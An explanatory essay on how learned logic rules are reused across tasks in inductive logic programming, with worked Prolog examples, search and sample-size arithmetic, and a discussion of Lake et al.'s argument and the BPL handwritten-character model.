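# Reusing logic rules across tasks, and Lake et al.'s argument that such reuse marks human-like learning

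## Rules, tasks and transfer: what the debate is about

Reusing a logic rule means taking a rule learned for one task and making it part of the rule for another. In the standard example, a learner that has worked out what a parent is can define a grandparent in one line, as a parent of a parent. Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science disagree about how important this ability is. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argued that people learn quickly because they build new knowledge out of pieces they already have, and that machines meant to learn like people must do so too. Critics expect the same ability to arise in general-purpose neural networks without anyone putting rules into them.

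### Learning a rule from examples

Suppose a learner starts with some facts about a family: Ann is the mother of Bob, and Bob is the father of Cora. "Mother" and "father" are predicates. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of given objects, so mother(ann, bob) is true and mother(bob, ann) is false. A logic rule is a statement with variables that defines when one predicate holds in terms of others. Two rules define "parent":

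```
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

X and Y are variables, which can stand for anyone in the family. The sign ":-" reads as "if". The predicate to its left is the head of the rule, and everything to its right is the body. With "parent" in hand, one more rule defines "grandparent":

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
```

The comma reads as "and": X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and that Z is a parent of Y. "Ancestor" takes two rules, and the second has "ancestor" in its own body:

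```
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Y).
ancestor(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y).
```

Programmers call such a definition recursive. These two lines cover grandparents, great-grandparents and every earlier generation. Without recursion, a learner would need a separate rule for each.

A person could type these rules in, but inductive logic programming (ILP) is the field that tries to learn them from examples and background knowledge, which is the set of predicates a learner already has when it starts a new task. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes the most common version of the problem. The learner receives background knowledge, positive examples such as grandparent(ann, cora), and negative examples such as grandparent(ann, bob). It then searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply every positive example and no negative one. The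 negative examples exclude rules that are too general. For instance, the rule "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of somebody" correctly implies that Ann is Cora's grandparent, but it also implies that she is Bob's, when Bob is her son. Real data contain mistakes, so most systems try to imply as many positive and as few negative examples as they can.

Without restrictions, a system has infinitely many rules to try. A common remedy is to give it a template, such as P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Z), R(Z,Y), and leave it to find predicates for P, Q and R. If the background knowledge contains only "parent", filling in the template for "grandparent" is trivial, since "parent" must replace both Q and R.

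The same task is harder for a learner that has only "mother" and "father". A correct definition then takes four rules, one each for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. Cropper and Dumančić use this case to show the value of inventing predicates. A system that can invent a predicate that is true of X and Y whenever X is Y's mother or father needs only three short rules instead of four longer ones. The system has no name for this predicate, but a human reader would call it "parent". Because learned rules have the same form as background knowledge, the system can add the predicate's definition to its background knowledge and use it again when it learns "ancestor".

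ILP is one form of program induction, which means finding a program that explains given examples. In ILP the program is a set of logic rules, but in other forms it can be a short piece of ordinary code or a procedure for drawing a letter stroke by stroke.

### Compositionality: a claim about meaning and a claim about learning

Much of the debate depends on the word "compositionality", which covers two easily confused claims. In the strict sense, it means that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) calls this a fundamental presupposition of most contemporary work on meaning in language. "Ann is a parent of Bob" and "Bob is a parent of Ann" differ in meaning because the same parts are arranged differently. Idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are the familiar exception, since nobody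 could work out their meaning from the words alone.

That principle doesn't cover learning. The grandparent rule has the same meaning whether the learner discovered "parent" itself, got it from a programmer, or will never use it again. The claim that old parts make new wholes easier to learn is a separate, empirical one. Whether it holds depends on whether the learner kept the right parts and can find them when it needs them.

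The learning claim can fail even when the claim about meaning holds. In the template above, one predicate in the background knowledge gives one way to fill Q and R, ten predicates give a hundred ways, and a hundred give ten thousand. Each stored rule may shorten some future solution, but it also adds combinations to try. Cropper and Dumančić report that too much irrelevant background knowledge harms learning in practice.

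The two claims are still linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that compositionality may help explain how anyone can learn a language, because it limits what a complex expression could mean. Lake and colleagues write that building a new concept from previously learned parts is also a case of learning-to-learn, but that some kinds of compositionality rely much less on previous experience.

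### What a neural network keeps

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on another. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forward transfer, where earlier tasks help later ones, from backward transfer, where later tasks improve performance on earlier ones. Reuse, a narrower idea, means using something learned earlier, such as a rule, a program or a piece of a network, as part of the solution to a new task. If using "parent" in the rule for "grandparent" makes that rule quicker to learn, reuse has produced forward transfer. Forward transfer can also happen without reuse of a separate part, most clearly in neural networks.

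A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, each with a number attached, its weight. As Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) explain in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, a unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activity of the units that feed into it, as it has since the first networks. In training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeatedly, across many examples. Whatever the network has learned is therefore in its weights, with no separate written rule for a concept such as "parent". The same weights usually serve every task. When training moves on to a second task, the algorithm changes the weights to reduce errors on that task, and nothing in the basic procedure preserves the values on which the first task relied. Performance on the first task can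 collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. By contrast, an ILP system that adds a rule for "grandparent" leaves its rule for "parent" unchanged. Remedies for networks include mixing old examples into the new training and limiting how far the weights may move.

Transfer is also possible without a separate part, through learning-to-learn, or meta-learning, which means becoming faster at learning new tasks through experience of earlier ones. One well-known technique is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) describe in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. The network begins with a set of starting weights and trains on one task. The algorithm then changes the starting weights so that training from them would have worked better. It repeats this over many tasks and ends with a starting point from which a new, related task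 takes little further training. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention a network trained this way on artificial formal languages. When it later trained on English, it coped somewhat better with structures deeper than those it had trained on.

That is both forward transfer and learning-to-learn, yet only an initial value for every weight in the network passed from the old tasks to the new one. Nobody built in a part that one could take out, label and reuse elsewhere. A network without such explicit parts may still have structure, because something like parts may form inside its weights. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in one family of simple tasks, the weights of networks trained with MAML could be recombined to solve further tasks with high accuracy.

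### The older quarrel

The dispute goes back to the 1980s, when neural networks first became popular as models of the mind under the name of connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn disputed that such networks could explain thought, based on two features of human thinking. Productivity is the capacity to produce and understand indefinitely many thoughts and sentences with finite means. Systematicity is the fact that some abilities come together, so anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".

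Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A traveller can memorise one page without knowing the next, and so might know how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Native speakers are never in that position. They explained this by arguing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means about the same thing in both. A mind that works on structured symbols gets systematicity from its design. A network can have it too, but nothing in its design stops it from having one of the two thoughts without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks might describe how the brain runs a system of symbols, but not how thinking itself works.

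They put more weight on systematicity than on productivity because it was harder for opponents to dispute. Nobody ever utters infinitely many sentences, so a connectionist could decline to treat human ability as unlimited. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, did so, pointing out that people flounder on sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". A handful of short sentences is enough to show systematicity, without assuming that human ability is unlimited.

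The main connectionist answer was that a system can behave according to a rule without containing one. Rumelhart hoped for a single process that would produce both the regular cases and the exceptions. He and McClelland trained a network on the past tense of English verbs, and it came to behave as if it had learned the rule. In Lake and colleagues' summary of this view, rules and grammars are useful but possibly misleading descriptions of lower-level processes.

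*Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes how Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to answer questions about two families, one English and one Italian, such as who Victoria's mother is. The two family trees had exactly the same shape. Hinton held back four of the relations for testing, and the network got three right on one run and all four on another, although it contained no rule for "mother" or "grandfather". Four questions are a very small test, but the result shows that a network can complete a family tree it has seen only in part, which is much of what the ILP system does with its rules.

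Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge was about explanation, so passing a test would not have met it, even a test with a thousand questions. They imagine a language with just four sentences, which say that a or b stands in some relation to a or b. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and nobody has only three. Much recent work instead measures systematic generalization, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. A network can do well on this measure of behaviour while the question of why it does so stays open.

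Both sides still have defenders. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, hold that modern networks come close enough to people in compositionality, productivity and fast learning to undermine the old argument that human minds must use symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that the challenge has not been met.

### Three positions

For the narrower matter of how a learner should carry knowledge from task to task, there are three main proposals:

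- Reuse explicit rules. The learner keeps a library, a growing store of rules or programs, and builds the solutions to later tasks out of what is in it.
- Reuse neural modules. The learner is a network made of separately usable trained pieces, called modules, and it combines them in different ways for different tasks.
- Let a general network learn to reuse. Nobody marks out the parts in advance; a single network trains on a great many tasks, and the ability to recombine what it knows is supposed to emerge from that training.

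The debate is about three questions. Does a store of learned rules speed up new learning, even after counting the time spent searching it? Do people learn new tasks by recombining rules, or only behave as if they do? Does fast transfer need explicit parts?

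## Why a learned logic rule can be used again

The argument for keeping explicit rules is that a logical definition means the same thing wherever it appears. A learner that has worked out "parent" can use it in any later definition without checking whether the new context has changed its meaning. Cropper and Dumančić call transfer trivial in ILP because a system can store what it learns directly in its background knowledge. Storing a rule is indeed trivial, but whether it makes the next task easier has to be calculated, and sometimes it does not.

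### New objects and new rules

A learner can reuse a rule by applying it to new objects or by putting it inside a new rule. Logic supports both uses, for different reasons.

From the facts about Ann, Bob and Cora, a system learns the rule grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y). The rule contains variables instead of names, so it also covers families that the system has never encountered. To apply it to Dev, his daughter Esha and her son Farid, the system replaces X with Dev, Z with Esha and Y with Farid. Logicians call this a substitution, and it must replace both occurrences of Z with the same person. Otherwise, as long as Dev had a child, he would count as the grandparent of anyone who has a parent.

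A true general rule stays true when its variables are replaced consistently, because the general claim already covered each particular case. SLD resolution, the standard procedure for answering questions from a set of rules, relies on this. It matches the question to the head of a rule, makes the substitution, and treats the conditions in the body as new questions, until facts have settled all of them. Strass (2022), in the university lecture *Least Herbrand Models*, gives two guarantees for rules without negation. Every answer the procedure finds follows from the rules, and for every answer that follows, some run of the procedure finds it or a more general one.

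Putting a rule inside another rule preserves meaning because the learner could always replace the old predicate by its definition. Doing this for both uses of "parent" in the rule for "grandparent" gives back the four longer rules that a learner without "parent" would need:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
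grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

Unfolding a rule means replacing a predicate in its body with that predicate's definition. Unfolding "parent" in the "grandparent" rule makes the rule longer, but it still picks out the same grandparents, so "parent" works as an abbreviation. A recursive predicate such as "ancestor" can't be unfolded completely, because each replacement leaves another "ancestor" in the body, but its rules still determine who counts as an ancestor.

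A system can apply a learned rule to new cases without using it to learn other rules. It might learn fifty rules that contain variables and are valid for every family, yet build each one from scratch. Knowledge transfers between tasks only when an old rule shortens the search for a new one.

### What a new definition can disturb

One can work out everything that a set of rules implies by starting with the facts, applying every rule wherever its body is true, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. Apt and van Emden (1982), in *Contributions to the Theory of Logic Programming*, identify the end point with the program's least model, the smallest set of conclusions that satisfies all the rules.

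When another rule is added, every old rule that applied before still applies, because the facts that made its body true are still there. The program therefore reaches all its old conclusions, and possibly new ones. Logicians call a logic with this property monotonic, and rules without negation have it. An ILP system that only adds rules therefore avoids the catastrophic forgetting that occurs in neural networks. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel, 2026) describes a system that starts with no knowledge and progresses from number symbols to division without any lesson overwriting an earlier one.

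The guarantee means that adding a rule won't remove existing conclusions, but the new rule can still add false ones. If a system adds the mistaken rule that X is a parent of Y whenever X lives with Y, it still identifies all the true parents, but it also labels some flatmates as parents. It then wrongly concludes that some of those flatmates are grandparents.

Negation removes even the guarantee against loss. In most logic programs, "not" means that the system can't prove something. Take this rule:

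```
childless(X) :- person(X), not has_child(X).
```

If the system's facts include no child of Cora's, it infers that Cora is childless. Once a daughter is added, that conclusion no longer follows. The rule is still correct, but the conclusion depended on there being no proof that Cora has a child, and the new fact provides one.

ILP systems reuse stored predicates under negation. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system that learned poker hands one after another, with a language model proposing new predicates. While learning "one pair", it stored a predicate for hands that contain two cards of the same rank. It later defined a straight, five cards in sequence, as a hand whose highest card is four above its lowest and which does *not* contain two cards of the same rank. That definition works as long as nobody widens the stored predicate. Suppose a later task were about blackjack,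 where jacks, queens and kings all count as ten, and the system added a rule treating them as the same rank. It would then find two cards of the same rank in a straight from nine to king, and stop recognising it as a straight. A library that uses negation must either freeze its definitions or, whenever one changes, recheck everything built on it.

Even without negation, the order of rules can matter in practice. Prolog, the main logic programming language, tries rules in a fixed order, so a badly placed recursive rule can make it loop forever and never reach an answer that logically follows.

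### How much search a stored rule saves

A learned rule is safe to reuse because its meaning is preserved. The argument that reuse also makes learning fast is based on counting candidate definitions. In a graph, which is a set of points joined by links, a learner might have to define when a path of exactly eight links leads from one point to another. It has ten relations to choose from, of which "edge" (a direct link) is the right one. It also knows that the definition is a chain of conditions, each starting at the point where the previous one ended. With eight conditions and ten choices for each, there are 10^8 (a hundred million) candidates, and only one has "edge" in all eight places.

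Suppose that the learner instead meets three tasks in turn and stores each solution:

```
two(X,Y)   :- edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y).
four(X,Y)  :- two(X,Z), two(Z,Y).
eight(X,Y) :- four(X,Z), four(Z,Y).
```

The first search has 10 × 10 = 100 candidates. The second has 11 × 11 = 121, because "two" has joined the list of relations, and the third has 12 × 12 = 144. The total is only 365 because the learner adds up three small searches, whereas in a single search the eight choices multiply. Storing only "two" also shrinks the search a lot, since the eight-step path then needs four conditions, which means 11^4 = 14,641 candidates.

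Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, applied the same idea to a simplified version of the US tax definition of a dependent. The input is seven yes-or-no facts about a person, such as whether they are in college. The definition has seven lines, each of which joins two earlier items with "and" or "or", and the last line determines whether the person is a dependent. *Hierarchical Concept Learning* (He, 2017), a set of lecture notes on this method, gives a formula for the number of possible lines at each stage, which is 170 for the first line and 626 for the seventh. A learner that takes one line per lesson has a total of 2,646 candidates to consider, compared with about 6 × 10^17 for a learner that searches for the whole definition at once.

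Rivest and Sloan conclude that reusing learned parts can make learning feasible as well as faster. On a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can learn arbitrary formulas of this kind from examples alone. If a teacher breaks the formula into parts, their method can learn any of them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. I think this is the best theoretical argument for reuse, though it depends on a teacher who knows the right parts, puts them in order and labels examples of each.

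This help has a price, since every stored relation also enlarges later searches. Suppose the learner has added 90 relations to its original ten. A search for a rule with three conditions then grows from 10^3 = 1,000 candidates to 100^3 = 1,000,000. To come out ahead on the eight-step path, the stored relations have to make the rule much shorter:

| Relations added to the original ten | Candidates for a three-condition rule | Longest rule that still beats the original search of 10^8 |
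|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 7 conditions |
| 10 | 8,000 | 6 conditions |
| 90 | 1,000,000 | 3 conditions |
| 990 | 1,000,000,000 | 2 conditions |

With 90 extra relations, halving the rule's length only breaks even, since 100^4 is also 10^8. *Playgol* (Cropper, 2019) gives the general condition for a target that needs n rules when p predicates are available. In theory, adding c predicates that make the target k rules shorter reduces the number of examples needed when n ln(p) > (n − k) ln(p + c), where ln is the natural logarithm. The third column of the table uses the same inequality, with n and k counting conditions instead of rules.

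A learner doesn't know in advance which predicates it will need again, so keeping one may help or hinder later learning. Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, analyzes this tradeoff for systems that choose a predicate for the head of each rule as well as for its two conditions. With ten predicates and one template, a program of three rules has up to 10^9 candidates. Adding an eleventh predicate raises this to about 2.4 × 10^9 if the predicate is useless, but lowers it to about 1.8 million if the predicate saves one of the three rules. Keeping the predicate therefore reduces the expected number of candidates only if it has a better than 58 percent chance of being useful. With a hundred predicates already stored, the threshold falls to about 9 percent because one more makes little difference to a large collection, though many small increases can still add up.

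Both effects appear in the arithmetic system that Magiera and colleagues built. It mostly needed tens to hundreds of candidates to learn which number follows which, but the searches grew sharply once the lessons reached recursive arithmetic, and several later tasks took around 100,000. They attribute the increase to the growing number of stored predicates, but argue that the later tasks could not have been learned without them. They concede that a good curriculum shifts much of the hard work from the learner to the teacher.

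### How many examples it saves

Fewer candidates also mean that fewer examples are enough to tell them apart. Take a candidate rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees with m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there are |H| candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this to δ, the risk of failure that the learner will accept, and solving for m gives the standard bound:

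```
m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))
```

If ε and δ are both 0.05, the rule must be right at least 95 percent of the time, and the risk of not finding such a rule must be at most 5 percent. The single search through 10^8 candidates then needs 429 examples, while the last of the three staged searches, with 144 candidates, needs 160. The saving in examples is far smaller than the saving in search because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

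The two earlier searches also need examples, 153 for the two-step path and 156 for the four-step path. All three searches together need 469, slightly more than the 429 needed for the single search. For this problem, then, reuse greatly reduces the amount of search and the number of examples needed for the new task, but it saves no examples overall unless the learner had to learn the shorter paths anyway. Reuse can save examples overall when the target path is longer. A sixteen-step path would need 797 examples in one search and 632 in four stages.

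Even these figures understate how many examples the staged learner needs, because if three rules may each be wrong 5 percent of the time, their combination may be wrong more often than that. He corrects for this by dividing the permitted error and the permitted risk among the stages. An equal three-way split raises the requirements to 522, 534 and 544 examples, or 1,600 in all, and the last stage alone now needs more than the single search did. Reusing stored rules therefore saves examples on the new task only if those rules are exactly right, or very nearly. It is reasonable to hope for this with logic rules, since a rule with the wrong relation in it usually errs on far more than 5 percent of cases, and a person can read the rule and check it.

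The bound is also a worst-case guarantee, and learners often need far fewer examples than it requires. *Hierarchical Learning of Boolean Functions*, which models learning as a psychological process, finds that splitting a function into parts can greatly speed up learning, even when the learner learns the parts one at a time.

### Inventing the missing parts

So far, somebody has supplied the intermediate tasks. In predicate invention, the system tries to learn without that help. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021) says that a solution contains an invented predicate if it uses a predicate symbol that occurs in neither the background knowledge nor the examples. Invention is useful when it makes the best solution shorter. For example, inventing "parent" shortens the best solution for "grandparent" from twelve literals to seven, counting both heads and conditions.

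Sometimes a system can't find any solution without it. Suppose the template allows only two conditions per rule and the task is to remove the first three items from a list. The predicate "tail" removes one item, so the rule needs three tails and has room for two. The system can make up a predicate to carry the rest:

```
f(A,B)   :- tail(A,C), inv(C,B).
inv(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,B).
```

Here "inv" removes two items. To remove four items from a list, the system can use "inv" twice, so it already reuses the invented predicate within a single task.

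Inventing a predicate is hard because a system has to decide when to invent one, how many arguments to give it, and whether it is good enough to keep. Cropper and Dumančić take these reasons from earlier work by Stefan Kramer. A template sets the number of arguments and helps the system decide when to invent, since it invents a predicate when the rule won't otherwise fit. The template doesn't help it decide whether to keep the predicate, which matters most for later tasks.

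Uninformative names can also make reuse harder. A system can keep using invented predicates called inv_1 and inv_2, but *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it is difficult to see what such a predicate is for and whether it is reusable. Yu and colleagues therefore had language models propose predicates with descriptive names, and ran each proposal in Prolog on examples so that the model could correct its mistakes. They disguised nine poker hands as a puzzle about trains so that the models couldn't rely on their knowledge of poker. When the cards had no fixed positions, the ILP system on its own learned none of the nine. The success rate was 58 percent with the language models' unchecked predicates and 80 percent with Prolog's checks.

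When Yu and colleagues removed the store of earlier predicates, success fell from 80 to 67 percent. The results for individual rules fit the search arithmetic well. A straight flush is both a straight and a flush, so two stored predicates supply nearly the whole rule, and the store raised success on it from 63 to 94 percent. A plain flush needs only one simple predicate, and there the store lowered success from 100 to 91 percent, apparently because the extra predicates interfered with the model's search.

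### Seventeen string puzzles

Lin, Dechter and colleagues (2014), in *Bias reformulation for one-shot function induction*, combined the stages and the invented predicates. Their system had to learn the kind of text changes people make in spreadsheets, such as turning "miKe dwIGHT" into "Mike Dwight", each from a single example. It started with simple operations, including copying a character, skipping a word and changing letters to upper case. The researchers chose 17 of 30 problems, the ones they judged learnable with these operations.

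The system first tried to solve every task with a single rule. It stored the solutions it found, then tried the remaining tasks with two rules, and so on up to five. At each level it could also invent predicates, which it stored with the solutions. Nobody told it which tasks were easy, so the easy tasks were the ones it solved first. For comparison, the same system also learned each task separately, with nothing carried over.

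Reuse never made a program longer and often made it much shorter. One task that took five rules from scratch took a single rule when the system could call on two predicates from an earlier task:

```
f03(A,B) :- f12_1(A,C), f12(C,B).
```

The system invented the predicate f12_1 while solving task 12. In a typical run, it could solve three of the tasks only with reuse. The more rules reuse removed from a program, the more time it saved, as expected from the exponential growth of the search. Learning each task separately was faster only when reuse shortened the program little or not at all, because stored predicates then add search time with little or no benefit.

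Accuracy on new strings was less impressive. When the system could write recursive rules, reuse gave consistently better predictions than separate learning. Without recursion, this advantage disappeared at the limit of five rules, because the starting operations were strong enough to build the programs directly. The system's accuracy was about 61 percent. On a version of the tasks with the letters scrambled by a simple code, Excel's commercial FlashFill tool reached 72 percent and human volunteers 87 percent. Lin and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they describe the system as approaching both. They acknowledge that choosing tasks to suit the starting operations rules out any general comparison, and that keeping every learned predicate would become a problem as the store grew.

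The experiment shows that a system can find useful intermediate rules without a teacher naming them, at least when the tasks include easy ones that lead to the hard ones.

### When reuse goes wrong

All of this assumes that the old rule fits the new task, which requires three things. The first is a shared vocabulary. If one set of records has parent(ann, bob) and another has guardian(ann, bob), a system that matches symbols finds no connection between them. The problem is worse when the symbols match but the order of the arguments doesn't. If the new records list the child first, the old rule for "grandparent" would pick out grandchildren without any warning.

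The predicate must also mean the same in both tasks. A school may record anyone legally responsible for a child as a parent, including adoptive parents. A rule for inherited disease that uses the school's "parent" will give wrong answers, even though the school's records are correct and the rule would be correct for biological parents. In logic, the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts, but a learner can't detect from logic alone that two people have used one word for different things.

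Finally, the stored rule has to be right, because its errors spread to everything built on it. Suppose that a learner saw only mothers while it was learning "parent", and stored only this:

```
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

If the rule for "parent" covers only mothers, it finds one of a person's two parents. The rule for "grandparent" is correct, but because it uses the "parent" rule, it finds only the mother's mother, one of four grandparents. The "ancestor" rule likewise finds only one of eight great-grandparents and, ten generations back, one of 1,024 ancestors.

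The faulty rule also interferes with learning. If Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Cora's father, then grandparent(ann, cora) is a correct positive example. But the correct rule for "grandparent" fails on it, because the learner can't show that Bob is Cora's parent. The learner may therefore reject the correct rule and search for a more complicated one. Rivest and Sloan identified this problem in their own setting, where a new concept may depend on two earlier ones. Both earlier concepts may be true of an example while the learner's versions of them are both false.

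Their remedy is for the learner to keep, for each part, every candidate definition that fits the examples so far. When it moves on to the next part, it uses only the examples on which all the stored candidates agree. The true definition is always among the candidates, so any answer they all share must be correct. When they disagree, the finished program answers "I don't know", and the learner can tell which part is responsible and ask the teacher for more examples of it. This works because each part in their scheme has a manageable number of candidates. In the family example, the learner would have kept both "mother" and "mother or father" as candidates for "parent", and a single example of a father would have ruled out "mother". Even a learner that had stored the wrong rule would only need to add the one for fathers. "Grandparent" and "ancestor" would then give the right answers with no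 further training, because both refer to "parent" by name instead of containing a copy of its old definition.

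## Lake et al.'s argument that people learn by reusing structure

Any learner with the right stored rules can avoid a long search. Whether people learn this way is a question for psychology, and Lake and colleagues featured it prominently in their account of what AI was missing. They released their paper in 2016, soon after neural networks had begun to match people at recognising objects and playing some video games. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 2017, with commentaries by other researchers and a reply.

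Lake and colleagues thought that these networks learned differently from people. Their argument was only about machines meant to learn and think like people. They accepted that engineers can build useful systems without copying the mind, and quoted a textbook's remark that artificial flight succeeded after inventors stopped imitating birds.

### The argument, step by step

Lake and colleagues don't number their premises. As a list, the part of their argument that concerns reuse looks like this:

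1. People learn new concepts and new games from very little data, and can then use what they have learned in many ways.
2. A learner that goes this far beyond its data must already know something that makes up the difference.
3. What people already know comes in parts that they can recombine, and it reflects the causes of what they observe.
4. Earlier learning therefore speeds up new learning most when the learner stores it as parts and causes.

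If all this is right, a machine meant to learn like a person should store its knowledge in that form too.

Lake and colleagues observe that people learn quickly. Children learn roughly nine or ten new words a day from the time they start speaking until the end of high school, often from a few examples of each. By contrast, the standard image collection for training neural networks in 2016 had hundreds or thousands of pictures of each kind of object. People also learn more from each example. Someone who has seen one picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle can recognise another, sketch a different version, pick out its parts and design a new vehicle from them. Lake and colleagues limit the claim to the kinds of concepts children learn as word meanings. They point out that people learn about logarithms and electrons slowly, and that machines already do better than people with financial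 and weather data.

A fast learner needs prior knowledge, almost as a matter of logic. One drawing of an unfamiliar letter fits countless concepts, such as any shape with two strokes, any shape of that height, or only that exact arrangement of ink. The drawing isn't enough to determine which concept is right, so the learner must already have some basis for choosing. Researchers call this basis an inductive bias, which means whatever leads a learner to prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit the data.

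The claim that people's knowledge comes in recombinable, causal parts is less secure, because nobody can observe those parts directly. Lake and colleagues rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its known rivals. A mental model made of parts and causes would explain how people can recognise, draw, analyse and invent after seeing a single example. The networks of 2016 usually did only one of these things and needed much more data to do it. Because the argument depends on which rivals are known, it would be weaker if somebody built a system that learned just as quickly and flexibly without such parts, even if we had learned nothing new about people.

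Here, a model is "causal" if the steps by which it generates data resemble, at an abstract level, the process that generates them in the world. A program that draws a "7" with pen strokes is causal because people write in strokes, while a network that fills in all the pixels of a convincing "7" at once is not.

The evidence that earlier learning helps most when the learner stores it in this form comes mainly from computer models. Researchers can remove parts of a model and measure how much worse it learns, which they can't do with a person. Lake and colleagues say they can't be sure how people get their knowledge of written characters, but they understand how their model gets it, and "we think people might be similar".

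### Letters as programs

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) introduced that model in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, and recorded the pen movements as well as the finished images. Lake and colleagues later used the name "Characters Challenge" for the problem of learning such characters as people do.

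Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a system that represents each character as a small program for drawing it. A stroke is the pen's movement from when it touches the paper to when it lifts off. Sub-strokes are the simpler movements within a stroke, separated by brief pauses. A relation determines whether a stroke starts at the beginning of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or independently of the others. A capital T, for example, could be a horizontal stroke and then a vertical one that starts partway along it.

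To make up a new character, BPL first chooses how many strokes and sub-strokes it will have, according to how common each number is in the alphabets it was trained on. It then picks sub-strokes from a library of basic movements learned from those alphabets, with each choice depending on the previous movement. It also sets their shapes and sizes and chooses how the strokes relate to each other. Running the resulting program produces a drawing. Each run adds some wobble to the strokes, moves their starting points slightly and distorts the whole character a little, so two drawings of the same character are never quite alike. A last step turns the pen's path into a black-and-white image.

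For one image, the probabilities multiply like this:

```
P(type, drawing, image) = P(type) × P(drawing | type) × P(image | drawing)
```

The vertical bar means "given". "Type" is the program for the character, and "drawing" is one run of it. For a new character, BPL works backwards from the image alone to programs that would make this product large. There are far too many programs to try them all, so a fast procedure proposes plausible ways of tracing the image, and BPL improves the most promising ones. To test whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits these programs to the second image and calculates how probable that image is, given the first.

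Earlier learning enters this formula in two places. P(type) contains the library of movements and the statistics on how they combine. P(drawing | type) contains what BPL has learned about how much drawings of the same character usually differ.

In the main test, each participant saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 images drawn by another person, all from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time. Forty people had an average error rate of 4.5 percent, and BPL had 3.3 percent. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, had an error rate of 13.5 percent, and a version designed to compare pairs of images had 8.0 percent. People could probably have done better than 4.5 percent, since they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

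BPL and the convolutional network had trained on 30 other alphabets, whereas most people know only one or a few. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum therefore retrained both on five alphabets, using two different sets of five. BPL's error rate hardly changed, at 4.3 and 4.0 percent, but the network's rose to 24.0 and 22.3 percent. Lake and colleagues base their comparison on these results, giving error rates of 23 percent for the best networks and 4 percent for people. They estimate that a person learns at most a few hundred character-like concepts through writing and drawing, so the roughly 150 characters in five alphabets are a reasonable match.

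Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum also disabled pieces of BPL to see which ones mattered. When they allowed only one stroke per character, which left no strokes to combine, the error rate rose from 3.3 to 14.0 percent, about the same as the convolutional network's. When they removed what BPL had learned about variation between drawings, the error rate rose to 11.0 percent. BPL uses that knowledge to estimate how much a second drawing of a character may differ from the first, which can't be learned from a single example. Much of BPL's advantage therefore depends on transferring knowledge that isn't a reusable part of a character.

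The same pattern appeared when BPL drew characters. Judges saw nine new drawings of a character by people and nine by BPL, and tried to identify the machine's. They were right 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were right 65 percent of the time with the one-stroke version and 80 percent with the version without learned variation.

Another test comes closer to the reuse of whole solutions. People and BPL invented characters with no alphabet to imitate. When BPL built its characters from general statistics about strokes, judges identified the machine 57 percent of the time. When it reused whole strokes from characters it had already analysed, they identified it 51 percent of the time. The difference is small, and different judges saw the two versions, but it suggests that reusing strokes made the characters look more human.

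These experiments show that a learner with the right structure needs little experience to reach human accuracy. They are weaker evidence about why the networks did worse. BPL trained on recordings of pen movements, while the networks had only the images, so they differed in data as well as structure. BPL's designers also built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. They describe its causal representations as "prewired", though they think a deeper form of learning-to-learn might construct them. BPL also represents less of a character's structure than people do. For instance, it doesn't represent symmetry, parallel lines, or the fact that the crossbar on a "7" is optional.

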